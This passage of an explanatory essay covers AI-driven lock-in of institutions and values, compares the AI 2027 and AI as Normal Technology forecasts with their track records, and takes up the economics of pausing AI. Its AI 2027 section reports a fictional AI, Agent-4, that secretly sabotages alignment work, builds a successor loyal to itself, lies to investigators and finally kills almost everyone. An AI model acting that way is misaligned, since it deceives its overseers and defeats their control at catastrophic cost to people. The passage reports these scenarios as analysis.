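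Economists have studied a more ordinary version of this. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Some customers prefer one and some the other, and they arrive in random order. At first, each buys the one they prefer. But if chance brings a long enough run of customers who prefer one technology, it improves so much that even people who would have preferred the other choose it, and every later purchase is predictable. Nobody could have predicted the winner beforehand, it may not be the better technology, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to displace it. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of an early lead that grew into dominance.

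Permanence and unpredictability conflict only when they concern the same feature. An AI might enforce one constitution forever while music, science and fashion kept changing unpredictably. Some irreversible changes leave most things open. If groups of settlers left for distant stars in different directions, people might never again be able to coordinate as one civilisation, but it would still be hard to predict what each group would become.

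### Persistent path-dependence

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that events in the lifetimes of people now alive are fairly likely to affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He is answering the objection that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing people do today will have permanent effects. Societies have always been changing, but MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always stops in one slot.

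MacAskill prefers "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape. In the cases that worry him most, powerful people could change society but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists also works poorly. If the United States or China became dominant after the invention of superintelligence, its system of government might later change many times, but which country had won could still make a lasting difference. MacAskill thinks the definition in "AGI and Lock-in" is the best available, and that it amounts to a large degree of predictable path-dependence. There is no sharp line between lock-in and path-dependence, because "notable" uncertainty has no exact threshold.

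His mechanisms either give people more control over the future or remove something that used to disrupt their plans.

| Mechanism | Source of change that it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Institutions run by AGI | Officials who depart from the founders' aims |
| Immortality | The deaths of rulers |
| Design of new beings | Generations that disagree with their parents |
| Self-modification | People who change their minds |
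| Near-complete technology | Inventions that upset the existing order |
| Global concentration of power | Pressure from competitors |
| Lasting advantage for defenders | Conquest |

He illustrates the first mechanism by imagining a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant. He illustrates the second with an imagined Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the government, police and army with copies of himself. A regime that could also design its citizens to support it would have little need for secret police.

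Some of the mechanisms have stronger support than others. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the greatest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Immortality may therefore do little to keep most dictators in power, because they usually lose it in other ways, but it may do a lot to preserve a regime that has already dealt with those other threats.

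The last mechanism could matter most in space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that trade redistributes what people start with. John D. Rockefeller had an enormous early advantage in oil, but Standard Oil doesn't dominate the world market today. MacAskill accepts that owners might trade or give away some star systems, but he still expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the initial one.

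Nobody would need all of these technologies at the start. Suppose a world government is very likely to stay in power for ten years, and in that time it finds a way to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen of these periods would add up to more than 1.3 million years. The point of no return could come long before anyone knew how to build an institution that lasts for a million years, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach that point.

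Longer periods are not enough, though. As with repeated releases of powerful AI, if the risk of failure stayed the same each time, the government would almost certainly lose power eventually. To reach escape velocity, a regime must keep getting better at holding on to power faster than new dangers appear.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. The estimate is consistent with a one in three chance that this century settles the future's value completely and a two in three chance that it settles nothing, but also with a partial narrowing that is certain to happen. It is a personal judgement, and MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will occur. Even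 if he is right, about two thirds of the variance would remain in 2100.

### What speed adds

Most of this argument would still hold if AI progressed slowly. A stored goal lasts just as long whether people took five years or five hundred to learn how to store it. A slow pace might not prevent lock-in either. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of entering one would be 63 per cent within a thousand years and almost 100 per cent within ten thousand.

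The main effect of speed is to bring the events that settle the future close together. MacAskill expects AI to accelerate research so much that the necessary technologies arrive within years or decades, so the future might go "quite suddenly" from open to largely settled. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts in the next ten years at over one in three.

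If the seven mechanisms in the table appeared a century apart, a different generation would deal with each and could learn from earlier mistakes. If they all appeared within 20 years, a country that voted every five years would hold four elections, and many of the same politicians and company directors would deal with all seven. People would have less time to deliberate, and whoever happened to be in power would matter much more.

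Speed could also give rulers a reason to seek permanence. Wars and shifts of power result largely from social and technological change, which AI could accelerate. Finnveden and colleagues think human leaders might then live through so much turmoil in a single year that they would have to make society far more stable to survive and stay in office for a normal lifetime. Much of the effort, such as enforcing international agreements or constantly vetting the AI systems that governments rely on, would be needed even for a few decades of stability. Extending the arrangement to centuries might take little more. In this account, speed causes irreversibility indirectly, through the decisions of frightened people who could also decide otherwise.

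### Drift and decay

Hanson, who had debated takeoff with Yudkowsky, reviewed MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He doubts that immortality would produce stable values, because firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it "rots" as programmers adapt it to new hardware and demands, until its parts depend on one another so heavily that further changes become very expensive.

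In another post, *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson extends this to legal codes, old firms and empires, and cites a 2023 study suggesting that premodern states became more fragile with age. He fears that a world government would decay in the same way.

An institution that could restore its original software at any time would avoid some of this. It would avoid more if the world around it stopped changing, since software degrades largely because programmers have to keep altering it. But if the institution let the rest of society develop, it would constantly face new situations that its original software might handle badly. It would have to choose between adapting, with some risk of drift, and preventing the rest of society from changing.

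Decay also doesn't necessarily end an institution. Companies eventually discard old software because somebody can write a replacement. A dominant institution would prevent anyone from building a replacement, so it might govern worse and worse for a very long time. Hanson's evidence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an institution would competently pursue its founders' goal for millions of years, but it is weaker evidence that people could get rid of the institution.

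An AI's values might also drift because it reasoned well. If careful moral thought led every mind to similar conclusions, an institution could keep different values only by refusing to think about certain questions. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to think about them.

### Rivals that don't go away

Hanson's other main objection is that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. For one set of values to rule everywhere, a single power has to take over, and he thinks MacAskill's only scenario for this is a sudden "foom", which Hanson considers unlikely. The scenario in "AGI and Lock-in" doesn't require a foom, because a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could agree to found the institution, though they might never do so.

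Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also considers competition the greatest difficulty. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, new generations, disorder and natural disasters, but wouldn't obviously stop societies from attacking one another.

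Karnofsky suggests three ways attacks might end anyway. A developer a few months ahead might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and overpower everyone else. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to staying out of one another's territory. Or settlements in space might be easy to defend. All three are uncertain. A lead of months grows into centuries only if the leader keeps making most of its own discoveries. A treaty would need enforcement, perhaps by AI that both sides could inspect, which would require much better tools for understanding AI than exist today. And defenders' advantages on Earth, such as castles and trenches, have always been temporary, as MacAskill notes.

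Even if competition continued, the range of possible futures might still narrow. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a precedent. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Competition among digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might similarly favour those that worked hardest or claimed the most space, until few others remained.

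Assadi thinks a world government, very strong coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future, and finds it hard to see what else could. He argues that only someone very confident about at least one of these conditions can dismiss the possibility of such a future. He gives no figures, but suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 50 per cent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defenders then have no great advantage. The probability of an evolutionary future would be 12.5 per cent.

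Karnofsky treats this kind of competition as predictable in important ways, although no government would have planned its result. He contrasts it with deliberate lock-in and with "true dynamism", in which major events stay unpredictable. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that one constitution will last forever, but it gives less reason to expect lasting unpredictability. He suggests that preserving dynamism might require special measures, which would themselves have to last.

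The most recent objection comes from Goldstein and Salib, who consider lock-in mainly a question about institutions, not technology, because no entity in history has had the uncontested dominance that "AGI and Lock-in" assumes. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance. Groups with different values can already make binding commitments through contracts and laws, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for these groups to prefer a bargain that AI enforced for a million years. They add that AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who relied on them.

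The historical record is limited evidence, because a world government hasn't been technically feasible for long, and nobody has ever had an army that never ages or disobeys. The possibility that AI agents would have their own goals makes lock-in less likely, but it doesn't affect what would follow if the institution's AI were aligned, as the argument assumes. Still, Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution without showing how one would arise, and any estimate of how likely lock-in is must depend heavily on that. Elections and divided powers offer protection as long as the army and police obey whoever wins, but they would protect much less if those forces were AI systems loyal to one faction.

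Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks nothing will last forever. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end an otherwise stable regime. That possibility matters a great deal for claims about trillions of years, but a billion years is still about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

### Permanence that people might want

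Lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, can be good or bad. They suggest that people might want to permanently secure basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. An institution could also resist all change except from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. The definition even covers a society that is willing to change its mind but probably won't, because it has already considered the arguments so carefully.

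*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the philosophy and politics blog Crooked Timber, quotes MacAskill's comparison of society to molten glass, which might set in a beautiful or deformed shape, or shatter. Because he expects society to settle into a lasting form, MacAskill proposed in *What We Owe the Future* that people might spend centuries in a "long reflection", safe from catastrophe, before doing anything irreversible. He recognised the paradox that people may have to lock in certain institutions to prevent a future faction from locking in its values.

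Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition for centuries could itself freeze values permanently. Goldstein and Salib add that economic growth of 3 per cent a year would make the economy about 360 times larger in 200 years. If people wanted to finish reflecting before such a transformation, they would have to prevent most growth in the meantime, which might require illiberal policies.

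A permanent AI institution would be less risky if it protected only the means of correcting mistakes. Goldstein and Salib argue that being able to vote out bad rulers and reverse bad policies becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain and lock-in becomes easier. An AI that only guaranteed free elections would leave almost every other question open. But it would need enough power to defeat anyone who tried to cancel an election, and its designers would have to decide in advance who could vote, including whether AI systems could.

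## Two forecasts compared: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

A permanent institution run by AI would need a founder with overwhelming power, and the arguments about lock-in mostly leave open how anyone would get it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives one detailed answer, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has superintelligence by December 2027. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a very different forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as gradually.

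### From research engineer to superintelligence in a year

The pace of the story depends on a "progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 3, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Build and run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
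| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with a few people still adding value | 10 |
| August 2027 | Match the best people at every research task | 25 |
| September 2027 | Outperform any human researcher, even at human speed | 50 |

An AI vastly better than the best human researcher follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

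The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of recent AI progress. The rest comes from additional computing power, which grows at its normal rate in the scenario, so the tenfold multiplier in June makes overall progress only about five times as fast. A shortage of computing power also slows the research on algorithms. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they can do as much thinking as 15 million people, but research goes only 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for experiments.

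Kokotajlo and his co-authors dated each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. If AI made research 50 times faster, ten years of human research would take about ten weeks. This is the feedback loop from the growth equations with estimates filled in, and the authors expect diminishing returns to end it eventually.

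### Two endings, four months apart

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs in September 2027 that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. A whistleblower tells the press in October. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it and one in which it votes 6–4 against.

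In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor gains influence through excellent advice and effective lobbying. The narrator later says that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. They could probably still have switched the AI off, but the economy was booming and hardly anyone wanted to. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after the point of no return.

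In the slowdown ending, the committee stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, shut Agent-4 down and restart an older model. They then build a weaker system whose reasoning they can read in English. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Later models are aligned, and the United States and China agree on a treaty. But the committee now controls the AI systems, and could return power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely.

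Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in this ending, only four months later than in the other. This delay matters so much because it comes while people can still go back to an older model, and they use the time to find out what is wrong with the newer one. Even then, the alignment team has only one chance to get superintelligence right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither ending and consider the slowdown's technical assumptions optimistic.

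AI 2027 is fairly clear about the limits of its foresight. Up to the end of 2026, it mainly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up those trends in the scenario. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. After October 2027, it guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than people, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It still tells a concrete story, on the view that this is more useful than saying only that the AI would find some way to win.

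Detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. For example, if a story has 20 independent details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12 per cent. Lifland accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario. The year in the title is also easy to misread. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but the dates by which they gave it an even chance were later.

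### Why AI might be normal

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides give an example from programming, in which the language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Organisations and habits adapt last. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that where mistakes have serious consequences, institutions and regulation can make adoption lag decades behind capability.

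Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as predictors of economic effects. A model may answer every question on a medical exam correctly, but that does not show that a hospital could safely rely on it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", doubt that a laboratory could build superintelligence just by automating its own research. They think that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as its design. The system would have to learn from extensive use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. They acknowledge that they may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself repeatedly.

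*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow diffusion and the strict speed limits. But both sides believe in bottlenecks. In *AI 2027*, the bottleneck is computing power for experiments, which OpenBrain already has in its data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor see the bottleneck as experience of the outside world, which the company would have to wait for. A commenter on a later joint statement by the two groups objected that sensors, websites and AI products already in use supply plenty of such experience. That may be true of travel bookings, but it is less convincing for a new drug, whose effects nobody has yet observed.

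Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and to make resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it, their main approach to catastrophic risk. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, a resilient hospital would patch its software and keep backups, while prevention would restrict who could use the AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens summarises them as arguing that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal.

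Resilience works well for harms that people can repair, such as a hospital's lost records, but nobody can restore a population after an engineered pandemic. The preference for resilience therefore relies on the claim that irreversible disasters are very unlikely or that ordinary defences would contain them in time. Slow diffusion makes containment easier but does not guarantee it.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
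|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI overtakes people within about a year, and the economy changes dramatically soon afterwards | Methods may improve quickly, but adoption takes decades |
| Reversibility | People can change course until about the end of 2027 | People can usually correct failures as they appear |
| Foresight | Trends are a good guide until the end of 2026, then a much poorer one | Earlier technologies show the general pattern, but not the details |

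In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't mean the word "normal" to imply predictability. They also explain why they find it hard to compromise with the other side.

### What the two groups agreed on

The two groups nevertheless agreed on a good deal. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They all expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, and progress speeds up only moderately. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years,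 the result would not be normal at all.

So the dispute is largely about whether a certain point is near and what happens after it. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. She suggests asking how fast fields such as batteries and robotics would advance once AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. Some people expect centuries of progress within months, while others expect about the same pace as now.

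The joint statement also contains forecasts, which all five shared despite very different expectations for the long term. They thought AI might reach expert level on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently early that year. If mathematics counts as science, that last forecast failed within a year, when AI solved problems that had been open for decades.

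### How the forecasts have done

Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method. In 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The best score by any model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the 85 per cent they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, though the leading American companies were closer together than in the scenario.

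The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the AI Futures Project's version of the grading, counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks was advancing at 104 per cent of the pace in one of the original model's projections, but only 66 per cent of the pace in a published graph that contained an error. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, after dropping some older predictions. It counted one chapter as a miss because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

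These are the authors' own grades, but outside forecasters had a similar record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom already expected very capable AI soon.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
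| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

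The forecasters did well on most benchmarks. They did worse on social and economic questions, predicting about half the revenue that companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. *AI 2027* also erred most on public concern, according to its authors. This matters because public pressure is one reason the committee in the scenario votes to slow down. If the public reacts late, the scenario's "race" ending becomes more likely, even if every technical forecast is right.

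People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected them later, so we can't tell from one-year forecasts who is right about the next ten years. One-year forecasts can also be wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, counts 33 of 69 as fully correct.

### Dates that keep moving

Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how computing power, human researchers and AI assistance drive AI progress. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new forecast as a delay, with automated coding in the early 2030s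 and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
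| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The first four rows give medians. Not all the rows are comparable, because the milestones differ, but the forecasts clearly shifted to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026.

The August update includes a simple version of the calculation. Let u be how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The update assumes that u − 1, the extra speed, doubles at regular intervals of d months. The time until u reaches the level of an Automated Coder, u*, is then

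t = d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were that u was 2, that d was 5 months and that an Automated Coder would need u* to be 20. Those values give 21 months, or spring 2028. But nobody is sure of the current value of u. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, though it considers this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, and they may well be too optimistic. With the other guesses unchanged, a u of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and a u of 4 gives autumn 2027. Better measurement of u could therefore reduce some of the uncertainty in the forecast.

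The largest revision came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR found the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's contribution accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. On those figures, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

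In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, by which they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

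This is a very large change to base mainly on one investigation. METR's ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. At 1.1, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only 8 per cent. METR said the 80 per cent was a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence that extra computing power did not cause the acceleration. Still, METR examined the feedback loop from inside a leading company, which makes its estimate more relevant than most public benchmarks.

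The forecasts are also conditional. Since August they have described what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments intervened and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would not have been wrong. Even a confident forecast of this kind leaves open whether the process is reversible, because it only covers what happens if people do nothing to stop it.

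### Two benchmarks nobody quite predicted

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, but tools are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

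People had broadly foreseen this. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. The joint statement later named the exam among the benchmarks that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. A forecast that something might happen is weak, though, because it would have been right whatever happened. The 2025 survey didn't ask about the exam, so it provides no median forecast to compare with the result.

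The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Neither *AI 2027* nor the 2025 survey could have predicted these scores, because the index didn't exist yet. The scenario has a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027, which is a relevant development but doesn't imply a particular score for 2026.

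More generally, Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years and that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are already known. New tests have to replace old ones before anyone can build a long record. A percentage score is also a poor measure of acceleration, because its growth must slow as it approaches 100.

The rise in the freelance index is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss than the rise in the exam score, because clients paid for the projects. But an agent that fails on most projects still needs somebody to check its work. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would have to be reliable in ordinary life, which neither benchmark measures.

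### Research speeds up, productivity barely moves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Across the US economy, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

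A huge increase in AI's abilities has had no obvious effect on national productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts this, but *AI 2027* predicts much the same for 2026, so the weak growth so far doesn't favor either forecast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months, and the economy changes dramatically only in 2028. Weak productivity growth would be evidence against *AI 2027* if it continued long after AI had surpassed people at research.

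*AI 2027* forecasts a feedback loop that has visibly started at one company. Whether it leads to superintelligence depends on the work that AI doesn't yet do. If AI did 26 per cent of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent, it would be five times as fast, and if it did 98 per cent, 50 times. So partial automation has modest effects, as both groups agreed, and the last few tasks make most of the difference. METR's figures imply a speedup of more than 1.35 times, perhaps because AI also speeds up the work that people lead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the remaining tasks to depend on the outside world, where faster thinking doesn't help much, but nobody can test this until AI does nearly everything else.

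The revenue figures are some evidence against slow diffusion. Combined revenue at the three companies grew more than sixfold in little over a year, faster than even enthusiasts had expected. But a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work to benefit from it, and the long delays the essay predicts are mostly in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with firms adopting AI quickly at first and then adapting to it slowly.

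### Policies for one forecast or for both

The joint statement lists several policies that all five signatories support:

- AI developers should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors evaluate their systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have legal protection.
- Governments should employ people who can assess AI and track its spread.
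- Nobody should give current AI systems independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Researchers should work on alignment, but society should also have defences that work if alignment fails.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which could be catastrophic.

Most of these measures make AI's progress more predictable to people outside the companies, which is useful whether change takes two years or forty. They are also fairly easy to abandon if they prove unnecessary. Both groups also want the benefits of AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use AI against attacks.

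The two forecasts differ on how much to rely on alignment and how much on other controls. *AI 2027* predicts that controls without alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as essential. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but put more trust in other controls. An alignment failure can be repaired if AI never becomes powerful enough to defeat those controls, but it may be permanent if AI does.

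The case for an international agreement to delay superintelligence depends much more on the forecast in *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Under this plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the changes reversible. The proposal makes little sense if superintelligence is out of reach. Relying mainly on resilience makes sense if failures stay small enough to recover from, but would be dangerous if they didn't.

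A government that can't tell which forecast is right could decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans based on long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent covers only one company and may not measure exactly the same thing. But it was below 1 per cent six months earlier, so a government that checked once a year might not learn that the threshold had been crossed until months later.

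## Pausing or slowing AI: when waiting is worth its cost

A government that can't tell which forecast is right may want AI companies to wait until the evidence improves. In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out when waiting makes sense. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wild area that a developer could build on now or later. If people will know more next year about what the area is worth undeveloped, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

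The French economist Claude Henry described the matching mistake the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who treats every uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

Waiting has this value only if the choice is hard to reverse and useful knowledge arrives in time. The developer would have little reason to wait if the land could be cheaply restored. Waiting also wouldn't help if nobody learned anything before the decision, because the developer would face the same uncertainty later.

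David Collingridge described a further difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could have planned its growth around trams, but hardly anyone knew what cars would do to streets and air. By 1970 the effects were clear, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

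In his dilemma, a technology's effects become easier to foresee as they become harder to reverse. Waiting to build a system therefore keeps options open, but waiting to regulate one that is already spreading closes them.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a company can build a powerful AI system. With probability 0.7 the result is good and worth +10, and with probability 0.3 it is bad and worth −20. The units are arbitrary and count everyone's gains and losses, not just the company's. If nobody can reverse the result, building now has an expected value of

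0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Never building is worth 0, so building is slightly better. If people could undo a bad result for a total loss of 2, the value would be

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4

The system is just as likely to turn out badly, but the mistake is much cheaper.

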